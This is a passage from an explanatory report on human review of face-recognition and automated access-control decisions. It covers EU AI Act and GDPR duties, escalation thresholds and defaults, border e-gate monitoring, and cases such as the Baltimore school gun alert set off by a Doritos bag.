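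Each of these conditions matters. An employee who sees only a blurred close-up cannot recognise the mistake, and one who has a clear picture but cannot compare strangers' faces is in much the same position. A guard who has two seconds before a possibly violent man walks past has no time to use either the picture or the ability. An employee whose manager reprimands them for every ignored alert may see the mistake and act on the alert anyway. If any condition is missing, most of the blame belongs to whoever could have supplied it, usually the operator.

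The mistake must also be one that the reviewer's check could reveal. The table applies this to the British cases.

| Case | Could the person at the door or till have noticed? | Who else could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rajah | Yes, they had a picture and could see him | Sainsbury's, by requiring staff to ask before ejecting anyone |
| Arnold | Probably, since he was paying and had scanned a loyalty card | Sainsbury's, with clearer instructions for handling an alert |
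| Long | Only by finding footage from three weeks earlier | Whoever reported him, and anyone who reviewed the report |
| Horan, at the second shop | Probably not, unless she could prove her innocence on the spot | The shop that listed her, and Facewatch |

The employees who ejected Rajah and Arnold deserve some blame on these facts. Arnold was standing still at a checkout, so there was no great hurry, and the managers who approached him presumably had the authority to let him pay. It would be unfair to blame the employee who turned Horan away from the second shop.

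Even in Rajah's case, blaming the individual employee is problematic. Sainsbury's says its reviewers are trained, but it has not published how many false alerts they catch. If an ordinary employee with the same training would accept one wrong face in seven, as the passport officers did, then punishing the one who made the mistake is largely punishing bad luck, because the next employee would be just as likely to make it. If nearly all of them would have noticed the error, the case for holding this one responsible is much stronger.

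Only the operator can find out which is true, for example with test alerts. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight that policies expect of them, and that a government agency should have to show that a human check works before relying on it. Retailers also have a legal reason to care whether the check works. Facewatch says that people's rights concerning automated decisions do not apply to its system because humans are meaningfully involved. But the ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* tells organisations that human input must be active and must really influence the outcome, so an employee who accepts every alert would not meet that standard.

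## What do European and British rules require, and what can an excluded person demand?

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require two people to confirm a watchlist match before a shop acts on it, at least where the system is a new design. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that could do more harm. A person turned away at a gate can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, or the version of it that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. None of these laws gives anyone a right to be let in. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act.

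### How an integrator can become the provider

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the "provider" of a "high-risk" system, a category that covers some gates but not others. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that the provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This is usually the vendor. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), attach the CE mark, register the system and correct faults. The operator is the "deployer" and has lighter duties.

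Under *Article 25*, on the European Commission's website, an operator or integrator can become a provider. A supermarket chain takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, and an integrator takes them over if it substantially modifies one. Changing the threshold within the range the vendor's instructions allow should not count as a substantial modification, but retraining the matching algorithm might.

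Changing a system's purpose can have the same effect. A face reader designed for staff doors is not high-risk. If an integrator connects it to a shopping centre's ceiling cameras and sets it to look for banned customers, the integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor is no longer responsible as provider for that installation, but it normally has to hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and give access for testing.

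The vendor owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system. One sentence in a manual could therefore leave a small integrator with a manufacturer's duties but without the vendor's documents. The integrator should check for such a sentence before it quotes a price.

### What the operator must do

*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's website, lists the duties of an operator that uses a high-risk system. The operator must follow the vendor's instructions, keep logs, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the operator controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative, which presumably applies to the pictures on a watchlist. It must also tell people if the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must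 inform workers and their representatives before they start using such a system.

If an operator has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and promptly tell the vendor and the authorities. Under this rule, Rite Aid would almost certainly have had to stop using a system that identified the same person in distant cities at nearly the same time.

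### Two people for every match

*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, contains the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which roughly means recognising people who are not taking part in the process. The operator may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A door that locks itself when it recognises a banned customer would break this rule, and a guard alone in a shop at night could not lawfully act on an alert.

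According to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the two people can come from different organisations, and one of them can be the person using the system. An analyst at a company that runs a shared watchlist and an assistant in the shop could therefore be the two people, as long as the analyst actually examined that match.

The rule covers only the identification. Even if two people had confirmed the alert at the Sainsbury's where staff ejected Warren Rajah, staff could still have approached the wrong customer.

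The Act exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement, but only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A border agency cannot waive it on its own authority because it has too few officers.

### Which gates are high-risk?

A system counts as remote biometric identification if it identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, apply this definition to dozens of examples. The table shows how it applies to systems that control access or monitor a site.

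| System | Remote biometric identification? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Border gate comparing a traveller's face with the passport chip | No | It only confirms that the passport belongs to the traveller |
| The same gate, also searching a criminal database | Yes | It also looks for people on a list |
| Face reader admitting staff to a power plant | No | Staff present themselves to get in |
| Face recognition at a stadium entrance, looking for banned fans | No | Fans have to step in front of it |
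| Cameras in the stadium's walls or ceiling, used to identify offenders after an incident | Yes | Fans take no part |
| Camera reading number plates | No | A number plate is not biometric data |
| Thermal camera detecting trespassers on a railway | No | It detects people without identifying them |

A system outside this category can still be high-risk. The Act has a separate category for border control, which covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people but not those that verify travel documents. Systems that infer emotions are also high-risk where the Act does not ban them. But a school scanner that looks only for weapons uses no biometric data, so the rules for remote biometric identification would not apply to it even if it stopped half the pupils every morning.

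The power plant example is confusing. The Commission defines verification as a one-to-one comparison, such as a face with a passport, but illustrates the exemption for verification with a door that compares each face with a database of everyone allowed to enter. The Commission itself calls this comparison "one-to-many". Under its own definition, searching a database to find out who someone is counts as identification.

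The Commission could reach the same result with a better argument. Identification is high-risk under this heading only if it is remote, and it is not remote when a worker stops and faces a reader, because the worker is actively taking part. The choice of argument would matter if the plant later moved the camera to the ceiling so that workers could walk in without stopping. The plant could then lose an exemption that depends on active involvement, but if the door counts as verification, the plant could argue that the camera's position makes no difference.

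The exemption for verification rests on the idea that it has little effect on people's fundamental rights, whereas remote identification can process the faces of many people who take no part. These reasons have little to do with how secure the door is, even though a stranger is more likely to get in by chance when the door searches all the staff records than when it checks only one. Other safety and security rules have to deal with the risk of an intruder at a power plant.

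### What counts as taking part?

According to the European Commission, people are active participants only if they consciously present themselves to a sensor that is installed in a way that encourages them to take part, so putting up a sign isn't enough. A passenger who walks up to a face reader to enter a metro station is an active participant, unlike one filmed by a ceiling camera. The Commission also exempts a checkpoint around a city square that compares visitors with a list of terrorism suspects, provided visitors know about the check and have to stand in a marked zone facing the scanner.

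A supermarket that scans everyone from a camera above the entrance therefore appears to be using a high-risk system. Arguing that its customers step in front of a camera, as in the stadium example, is weak if they never notice the camera. But if the supermarket installed a turnstile and made each customer stop and look into a lens, the two-person rule would no longer apply, even though the software, the watchlist and the risk of a false match might be the same.

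This distinction makes some sense. A customer who knows about the scan can refuse it and shop elsewhere, and secret surveillance does a kind of harm that an obvious checkpoint does not. But being mistaken for a thief is just as unpleasant for a customer who has stopped in front of a lens, and it is odd that customers would lose the second check because they were scanned at a turnstile.

Another example in the draft is a "smart corridor" that recognises registered concertgoers as they walk through, while security staff or automatic doors remove everyone else. The Commission reasons that people who registered are taking part. It does not explain why this is also true of people who never registered but whose faces the corridor scans anyway.

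The final guidelines may settle some of these points. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised to adopt them by the end of 2026. They still will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

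Other laws can make a system illegal whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. In 2021, before the AI Act existed, the Spanish data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for using face recognition to look for people whom courts had banned from its shops.

### Why adding a guard does not change the category

Under the European Commission's draft, a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a guard approve every alert. A system's category depends on what the provider intends it to do. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for that oversight to exempt them.

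The Act exempts some systems that only perform minor tasks, such as sorting documents or preparing material for a later assessment. According to the Commission, the exemption does not cover systems that give a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case. A program that shows a guard the shop's general rules on banning people might qualify, but one that identifies a particular customer as banned would not.

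Splitting a system into parts does little to avoid the rules either. Suppose a camera crops the faces, a cloud service compares them with a list, and an AI agent decides which guard to notify. The Commission would treat them as one system if their combined output materially influences the decision about a customer, even if one part would be exempt by itself.

### Old systems can stay as they are

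These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, mainly because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up enforcement authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including remote biometric identification. For AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then.

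The EU handles machinery, including motorised barriers, separately. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission must write equivalent AI safety requirements into machinery law. Vendors of motorised barriers will therefore have to look there for most of these requirements.

Many existing gates will be exempt from the new duties even after December 2027. The Act exempts a model that was already on the market, and the preamble to the July amendments, on EUR-Lex, extends this to later copies of the same model. A vendor that sells one unit in November 2027 can therefore keep installing identical units in other shops for years. The exemption ends when the vendor significantly changes the design. Face recognition companies often release new algorithms, so many will soon lose the exemption, but some may delay improvements to keep it. Systems intended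 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### A customer in Vienna asks why

Suppose a supermarket in Vienna scans customers' faces and checks them against a watchlist it shares with other shops. The system mistakes a customer, Eva, for a shoplifter, and a guard glances at the two pictures and tells her to leave. She may not know that software was involved. The GDPR requires the shop to tell people that it scans them, but Eva may have walked past the sign without reading it, and the guard may say only that she is banned.

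If Eva does suspect the cameras, she has to find out whom to ask. The GDPR places most duties towards her on the data controller, not on a processor, which only handles data on the controller's behalf. A vendor that only runs the software for the shop is usually a processor and can refer her back to the shop. A company that runs a shared list may itself be a controller, as Facewatch says it is in Britain. Eva may therefore have to work out from the privacy notices who does what, then write to both the shop and the list company.

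As a controller, the shop must normally give her a copy of her data within a month, though it can take two more months if the request is complex. The shop knows her only by her face, so she will probably have to send a photograph to identify herself. By then it may have deleted the footage. The picture that got her thrown out shows somebody else, whose privacy the law also protects, so the shop may refuse to show it to her. Without it, she cannot judge for herself whether the mistake was understandable.

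### Did the software make the decision?

Eva would have stronger rights if the software had made the decision, but the shop will say that its guard did. Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions, such as for decisions authorised by law, are narrower when the decision uses biometric data.

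A case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives Eva an answer to this. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the lender would not have been able to.

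By the same reasoning, the list company's match could be the decision if guards almost always follow its alerts. Eva would need to know how often they do, but the companies have those figures and she doesn't. In the New Zealand supermarket trial, staff approached someone after only about half of the alerts, so a European company with similar figures could argue that its customers' staff decided for themselves. If guards at Eva's shop had acted on 199 of the last 200 alerts, she would have a much better case, though the alerts might have been so accurate that a careful guard would also have acted on nearly all of them.

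Eva also has to show that the effect on her was significant enough. Losing a job or a loan clearly is, but a court might decide that having to buy her groceries across the road is not. Her argument is stronger if the list covers every supermarket in her district. An employee who loses pay because a door stays locked might also have a stronger argument than a shopper.

### What an explanation has to contain

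If Eva gets past these obstacles, the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in another Viennese case. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* reports that a phone company had refused a customer a mobile contract because of a negative credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*.

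The controller does not have to hand over its algorithm. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that if the controller says an explanation would reveal trade secrets or someone else's data, a court or regulator can look at the material privately and decide what to disclose. The CJEU also suggested that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result.

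For a face match, a useful answer might be that the system compared Eva's face with a picture supplied by another shop and gave the pair a score of 94%, just above the 93% needed to send an alert. Nobody could explain exactly why the software scored her face as so similar to the other woman's, but she does not need to know that to challenge the decision.

Getting such an answer can take years, and few people would pursue a case for that long over being turned away from a supermarket. The Viennese court sent its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union in February 2022, according to *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). The Court of Justice ruled three years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

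The AI Act provides another route, which remains open even if a guard checked the machine's output and made the final decision. *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's website, lets a person demand an explanation from an operator that based a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must still have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator then has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

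This would help Eva if the shop used a ceiling camera. The fan refused at the stadium entrance in the Commission's example could not use Article 86 on that basis, because the system there is not remote biometric identification. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a shop could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain, and the exemption for older models may give it another excuse afterwards.

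The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 will probably have limited practical impact alongside the similar right in the GDPR. Article 86 could matter more than that for wrongly stopped shoppers, because nearly every shop can point to an employee who looked at the alert.

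### The same customer in London

If Eva had gone shopping in London, she could have made a similar request for her data, but she could not have relied on the AI Act. The SCHUFA ruling would also have helped her less, because British courts do not have to follow rulings the Court of Justice made after the UK left the EU.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. British organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically, as long as they tell the people affected and let them put their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The law treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. This definition helps someone thrown out by a guard who barely looked at the alert, though she would have to find out how the guard decided.

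The British reform changed less for gates that use face recognition than for other gates. The law still sets strict conditions, such as explicit consent, for significant decisions that use biometric data to identify someone. A shoplifter is unlikely to consent explicitly to being refused entry, and Eva did not. A car park that reads number plates can let its software refuse a driver without meeting those conditions, and it has to offer the new safeguards only if the refusal is significant enough.

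Since June 2026, British organisations have also had to help people complain about how they use personal data, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. The acknowledgement doesn't have to answer the complaint, but it gives Eva a date to show the regulator if nothing else happens.

### How to stop it from happening again

The GDPR lets people correct wrong data about themselves, object to its use and sometimes have it deleted. These rights work reasonably well for someone a shop has listed by mistake. If Facewatch deleted the false report about Byron Long, for example, the alerts about him would stop.

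They do much less for Eva, because she was never on the list. Deleting her data cannot stop the system from making the same mistake next week. The shop could remove the other woman's picture if it is too blurred, or raise the threshold, but Eva has no clear right to insist on either. The shop could also store Eva's face with a note that she is not the shoplifter. She might reasonably dislike that, since a company that wrongly recognised her would then keep her biometric data permanently.

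An excluded shopper can complain to the data protection regulator, which can order the shop to change its system. But regulators receive many complaints and choose which to pursue. Even when they find breaches, they may impose no penalty, as in the ICO's Facewatch case.

Eva can also sue. The GDPR and its British version allow compensation for distress, which the EU's product liability law mostly leaves out. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the claimant must prove that it happened and that a breach of the GDPR caused it. A single false match does not prove a breach. Unless she finds others in the same position, a lawyer may well cost her more than she could win.

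Even if Eva wins, the shop may not have to let her back in, because private shops can generally turn customers away unless they discriminate unlawfully. The manager could apologise, pay her and still ask her to shop elsewhere, though most would want to avoid the bad publicity.

### China's rule on another way in

China has a more direct rule for people who cannot or do not want to use face recognition. Under national measures in force since June 2025, an organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose. If a person refuses, the organisation must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative. A resident whose apartment gate does not recognise her can therefore ask for a card or a code. The rule would not help Eva, because the supermarket was not verifying her identity, and a card could not have shown that she was not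 a thief.

European law reaches a similar result less directly. An operator that relies on consent to scan people's faces must give them a real choice, which usually means another way in. In 2024 the ICO ordered the British company Serco Leisure to stop scanning the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 employees to record their attendance, partly because it had not offered them a proper alternative. How the alternative works matters as much as the right to one. If residents who refuse the face reader have to ring a caretaker who goes home at six, they can't get in after that.

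## When should the machine hand the decision to a person?

A human check only helps if the case reaches somebody who has time to look at it and the power to change the result. The operator therefore has to set escalation points in advance, which are the conditions under which the machine must pass the decision to a person. For each escalation point, the operator also has to decide who receives the case, how long they have to answer and what happens at the door if they don't.

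### Two thresholds instead of one

A staff door with a single threshold stays shut for an employee who scores just below it, as it would for a stranger. If the door has two thresholds, it opens for scores above the upper one, stays shut for scores below the lower one, and sends the scores in between to a reviewer.

The right width for this middle band depends on the cost of a review and of each kind of error. Suppose a review takes £2 of staff time, admitting a stranger costs the company £10,000 on average, and refusing an employee costs £20 in lost work. The door should open by itself only if the chance that the person is a stranger is below 1 in 5,000, the point at which the expected loss from opening it equals the £2 cost of a review. By the same reasoning, it should refuse entry by itself only if the chance that the person is an employee is below 1 in 10.

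This assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they accepted 14% of strangers, as the Australian passport officers did, it would be risky to send them anyone who was probably a stranger. The door should then refuse entry without review when the chance that someone is a stranger exceeds about 1 in 80, which makes the middle band much narrower. Reviewers are more useful if they can find out something the camera can't, for example by ringing the employee's manager.

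The operator has to test how often people at each similarity score turn out to be employees, because the scores are not probabilities. The operator may also have less freedom to automate decisions when using a watchlist. Under the EU's two-person rule, for example, even a very high score could not trigger an automatic refusal.

### Cases the score cannot reveal

Even a perfect match cannot show whether the person has just collapsed in the gate or is a child travelling with a stranger, so these cases need separate triggers that hand the decision to a person. Frontex, the EU's border agency, tells countries to stop two people who enter a gate together, and to send anyone carrying a child to a manual check.

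The machine must also hand the decision to someone who can judge the case. Neal (2022), in *An inspection of ePassport gates*, describes a message that prompted the officer monitoring the UK's gates to approve each traveller aged 12 to 17. The officer was supposed to check that a responsible adult was with the child. But these officers were rarely close enough to speak to travellers, and some could not contact the staff beside the gates. Neal thought staff in front of the gates could make this check better.

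A lost connection is another good reason to hand over the decision. An edge device can keep admitting people on its stored list and refer everyone else to a person, because some of them may have joined since the list was last updated.

The machine should also hand the decision to a person after repeated refusals. Someone with a bandaged face may fail every time, whereas a reader that wrongly rejected 1% of attempts at random would reject only one employee in 10,000 twice in a row. A third attempt is therefore often pointless. Unlimited attempts would also give an intruder more chances of a false match.

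### If nobody answers

At Heathrow in 2023, an officer with no radio or desk telephone had to leave the referrals desk to deal with a traveller who was the subject of an alert. A colleague called the control room on a mobile phone. A senior officer arrived eight minutes later and asked, "Did somebody call?", according to Neal.

An escalation point therefore needs a time limit and a default action for when the limit runs out. The table lists some suggested defaults, but the right choice depends on the site.

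| Case | Time limit | Default |
|---|---|---|
| A staff door rejects an employee twice | 2 minutes | A card and a code open it |
| A shop's watchlist produces an alert | Until the customer moves on | Staff do nothing |
| A hospital medicine store rejects a nurse | 1 minute | The door stays locked and the call goes to a second named person |
| An apartment block rejects a resident on a freezing night | 2 minutes | The lobby opens, but the inner doors stay locked |
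| A car park barrier will not let a driver out | 1 minute | The barrier rises and the operator sends any bill later |
| Someone collapses in an office gate | None | The gate opens and an alarm sounds |

The default, meaning what the system does when no person responds, determines who suffers when the operator employs too few people. If the door stays shut, the operator saves money by not answering, and the person is stuck outside. If it opens, an intruder only has to come when nobody is on duty. A second way to prove identity, such as a card and a code, avoids much of this problem. A shop that does nothing by default will sometimes let in a violent offender, but the alternative is to confront a customer whom nobody has checked.

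Since the operator chooses the default, it should answer for the result. It cannot blame a reviewer who was not there.

A named person must be able to overrule the machine, with a named deputy for when that person is away. Frontex reports that some border gates let the monitoring officer admit a traveller who has failed the face check. Somebody also needs the power to shut the whole system down. In August 2020, Heathrow withdrew the staff who helped travellers use the gates, to save money during the pandemic. After several people had entered gates with babies, Border Force closed the gates in Terminal 2 on 13 September. The gates reopened two days later, after the airport had put four or five employees in its arrival halls.

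### People must be able to get out

When the power fails, a fail-safe electric lock releases and a fail-secure one stays locked. "Safe" refers to the people in the building, not the property. A magnetic lock is fail-safe because it needs electricity to hold the door shut. A backup battery can keep a fail-safe lock shut during a power cut. A lost network connection is a different problem, because the lock still has power and the controller can still operate it.

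Neither type should trap anyone. A fail-secure lock normally keeps people out but still lets those inside open the door with a handle or push bar. The Life Safety Code, a model code that many American states use, generally requires exit doors to open from the inside without a key, a tool or special knowledge. In England and Wales, emergency doors must open easily and immediately for anyone who may need them.

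Some magnetic locks release when a sensor detects someone approaching from the inside. In case the sensor fails, American codes also require a button beside these doors that cuts power to the lock without relying on the access control software. The lock must then stay open for at least 30 seconds. A person can therefore still leave even if the software has classed them as an intruder.

Prisons and some dementia wards are among the exceptions. Some other buildings may use doors that sound an alarm and open after 15 seconds, but a fire alarm must release them at once. An ordinary shop cannot let its face recognition system lock the exits when it flags a suspected thief.

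Rules about leaving a building do not generally give anyone a right to enter it. But tall buildings often need stair doors that unlock in an emergency, so that people who meet smoke on the way down can go back in on another floor.

### How many reviewers does a door need?

Suppose employees enter a large office 5,000 times a day, and the door readers refer 1% of those entries, or 50, to a person. If 30% of the referrals come in one hour of the morning, 15 people need help in that hour. At three minutes each, helping them keeps one officer busy for 45 minutes.

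People may have to wait even though the officer is free for 15 minutes of each hour, because they do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, they wait an average of 4.5 minutes for the officer. The formula is *ρs*/[2(1 − *ρ*)], where *s* is the time each case takes and *ρ* is the share of the hour for which the officer is busy, here 0.75. The next table shows how quickly the wait grows.

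| Share of entries referred | Referrals in the busy hour | Work for one officer | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.5 | 22.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| 1% | 15 | 45 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 1.2% | 18 | 54 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 2% | 30 | 90 minutes | Keeps growing, with about 10 people still unserved after an hour |

These are long-run averages, so the waits would be shorter in a rush that lasted only an hour, especially in the third row. But the table shows why a small problem, such as glare from the morning sun, can overwhelm a reviewer who was coping the day before.

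A second officer would cut the 4.5-minute wait to well under a minute. Both would then have little to do in the afternoon, so a manager might give one of them other work or press a single officer to check people faster. Reducing unnecessary referrals is often better. At Stansted in 2023, Neal found six officers handling gate referrals, many of which were caused by out-of-date Home Office records.

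### How many gates can one officer watch?

Border agencies have more experience than most operators of handing decisions from a machine to a person. In the UK, border gates do not work unless an authorised user has logged in to the monitoring terminal. The table compares the rules with what inspectors found at British airports in May 2023.

| | Frontex guidance | UK guidance | What inspectors found |
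|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per monitoring officer | At most 7 on arrival or 10 on departure | Up to 10 | Up to two officers for 15 gates at Luton |
| Time at the screen | At most 30 minutes in steady traffic | 30 minutes, or an hour if necessary | 1 hour 45 minutes at Stansted and almost two hours at Luton |
| Officers watching the queue | No fixed number | At least two if more than ten gates are open | One at Stansted, with up to 30 gates open |

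In 2017, the UK raised the limit on how many gates one officer may monitor from five to ten, after automating more of the officer's decisions. If each traveller spends 20 seconds in a gate and all ten gates are busy, 30 people pass the officer each minute, or one every two seconds.

Frontex based its limits on field tests and countries' experience, and warned that people can only concentrate on a few things at once. One British officer told inspectors that three or four hours was fine, while another found it hard to concentrate after two.

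Neither inspection measured how many impostors tired officers missed. According to Neal, the Home Office's records suggest that gates rarely let someone through in error, and that faulty gates cause most of the known cases. But those records would not include an impostor whom nobody noticed. The inspections are good evidence that airports broke the time limits, but they do not show how much harm this did.

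An incident in 2023 shows why it is useful to have a person monitoring the gates. The exit doors of one gate stuck open, and a traveller could have walked through unchecked. The monitoring officer saw this, left the screen and stopped the traveller. Border Force's guidance to monitoring officers is not to leave their stations, but Neal credited the officer's quick response with preventing a possible breach.

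Long queues put pressure on reviewers to let people through. In *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (Tuckett, 2026), the current chief inspector reports that managers had pressed officers to admit travellers the officers wanted to examine further. Managers had to report long queues to their superiors, while refusals attracted less attention.

According to an official document on the UK Parliament website, the government argues that automation frees officers for the cases where they are most needed. This is plausible, since of 59 million non-British arrivals in 2025, officers refused entry to only about 18,000 who then left, or 0.03%. But in 53% of refusals with a recorded reason, the officer doubted that the person was a genuine visitor. A gate that matches faces to passports cannot judge whether a traveller plans to go home.

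The UK has begun to introduce gates that let eligible travellers through without showing a passport (Euronews, *What travellers need to know about the UK's new contactless e-gates*, 2026). They are in use at East Midlands Airport and will spread across the country by early 2027 (Burt, *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates*, 2026). Tuckett found limited evidence that the Home Office had considered whether travellers would still need to meet an officer at the border, or how such meetings would fit in. Checks before travel may replace some of these meetings. Frontex had also warned that as gates take over, there may be too few officers or desks to check everyone by hand when the gates fail.

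### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, an AI system that scans images from about 7,000 school cameras for guns, flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a weapon outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police pointed guns at the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, then handcuffed and searched him. He had been eating the Doritos after football practice.

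The school system and the police later published a timeline, which appears in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school safety facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local police station because it was after school hours |
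| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Reviewers at Omnilert had seen the picture first. They thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds, the company told The Banner, a local news outlet. The school system's reviewers then corrected the mistake within about two minutes.

The process failed at the next handover, from those reviewers to the principal, Kate Smith. The school system's spokesperson said Smith had received the alert but did not know the reviewers had cancelled it. Staff are supposed to receive cancellations as well as alerts, and the official statement does not explain why this cancellation had no effect.

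The school's police officer or the local station could still have caught the error by asking the central safety team about the alert. Someone working with the police department had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal called. But by the time officers arrived, the alert that reviewers had rejected had become a report of a person with a weapon.

Omnilert and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the picture still looked like a gun to most people. The police had shown Allen the picture, and he said, "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert refused to publish the picture, so outsiders cannot judge what it looks like. The company also expressed regret, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*.

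The school system first said that Smith had followed the protocol, then that principals were expected to work directly with central security staff. The police said their officers had responded proportionately to the information they had. Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether racial bias had played a part. The school system replied that the alerts concern objects, not individuals. That describes what the software looks for, but does not show that it is equally accurate for everyone.

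County officials called for a review, according to Tsui and Sottile's CNN report, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, said that when something goes badly wrong, "you have multiple failure points". The Banner reports that the school system promised annual reminders about the procedure, and the police promised to remind school officers what to do after hours.

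Annual training may not be enough for a principal who thinks there is a gun outside. Someone who sees an alert and hears nothing more cannot tell whether the reviewers are still checking it or have cancelled it. The software could replace the alert on every screen with a clear cancellation notice, and the police could check the alert's status before sending armed officers.

Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Jason Stoddard, the head of school security there, told The Banner that principals "are not security experts". This arrangement would probably have prevented the police response at Kenwood, but if the gun were real and the security team were slow, the principal would lose time to lock the doors. The system could reduce that risk by automatically alerting the principal if nobody had reviewed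 the picture within, say, 30 seconds.

### Should a person always make the final decision?

People in the security industry disagree about how much AI should do alone. In *Responsible AI in Security*, Matusek, who directs AI strategy at the security vendor Genetec, argues that people must keep high-stakes decisions, such as whether to call the police, evacuate a building or grant access in an emergency. He says software cannot fully understand the context of such decisions. Security Today's *Pragmatism, Productivity, and the Push for Accountability in 2025-2026* similarly predicts that AI will collect the relevant rules, access history and anomalies and recommend an answer, but "people will make the final call".

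Supporters of AI agents can reply that people are slow, expensive and often tired, and tend to agree with the machine anyway. Spending ten seconds on each of the office's 5,000 daily entries would take a reviewer almost 14 hours. Ordinary card readers have also opened doors without human approval for decades.

Both sides can therefore accept automatic admission of people who clearly have permission. They can probably also agree that a person should decide whether to send armed police. The cases in between are harder. Suppose a nurse's card opens doors at two distant sites within five minutes during a night shift. An agent that suspends the card at once may stop a thief who has copied it, but it may also lock the nurse out. Waiting for a manager to wake up and decide lets the nurse keep working, but gives any thief more time.

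One compromise is to let the agent act first, but only briefly. It could block the card at the medicine store, keep it working at the nurse's other doors and call a supervisor. If nobody confirmed the suspension within ten minutes, the card would work again with a code. At a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses, though, the card should stay blocked until a person has checked.

Whether a case is routine depends on how much harm a mistake could do, how easily someone could reverse it and whether anyone would notice. A stranger whom an agent wrongly admits will not complain, so a low complaint rate is better evidence that the agent can safely refuse people than that it can safely admit them.

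The Security Event's *AI in Access Control* (2026) reports that the organisers of a British trade event in April 2026 asked a panel who owns the decision when an AI-assisted system takes an action. If an AI agent acts alone, there is no human reviewer to blame, so the operator must be able to defend its decision to treat the case as routine enough for a machine, including to a nurse who has been refused entry.

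## What must be recorded so that a decision can be traced?

An operator can defend a refusal only if it can find out why the person was refused. If Ruth, a laboratory technician, arrives at work at 06:58 on a Monday and cannot get in, an ordinary access log records only the time, the door, her card number and the word "denied".

Several explanations fit that line. The face reader may have failed to recognise her, or somebody may have changed its threshold over the weekend. The personnel department may have cancelled her card by mistake. The reader may have lost its connection and used an old list. So the vendor, the integrator and the operator can all blame one another.

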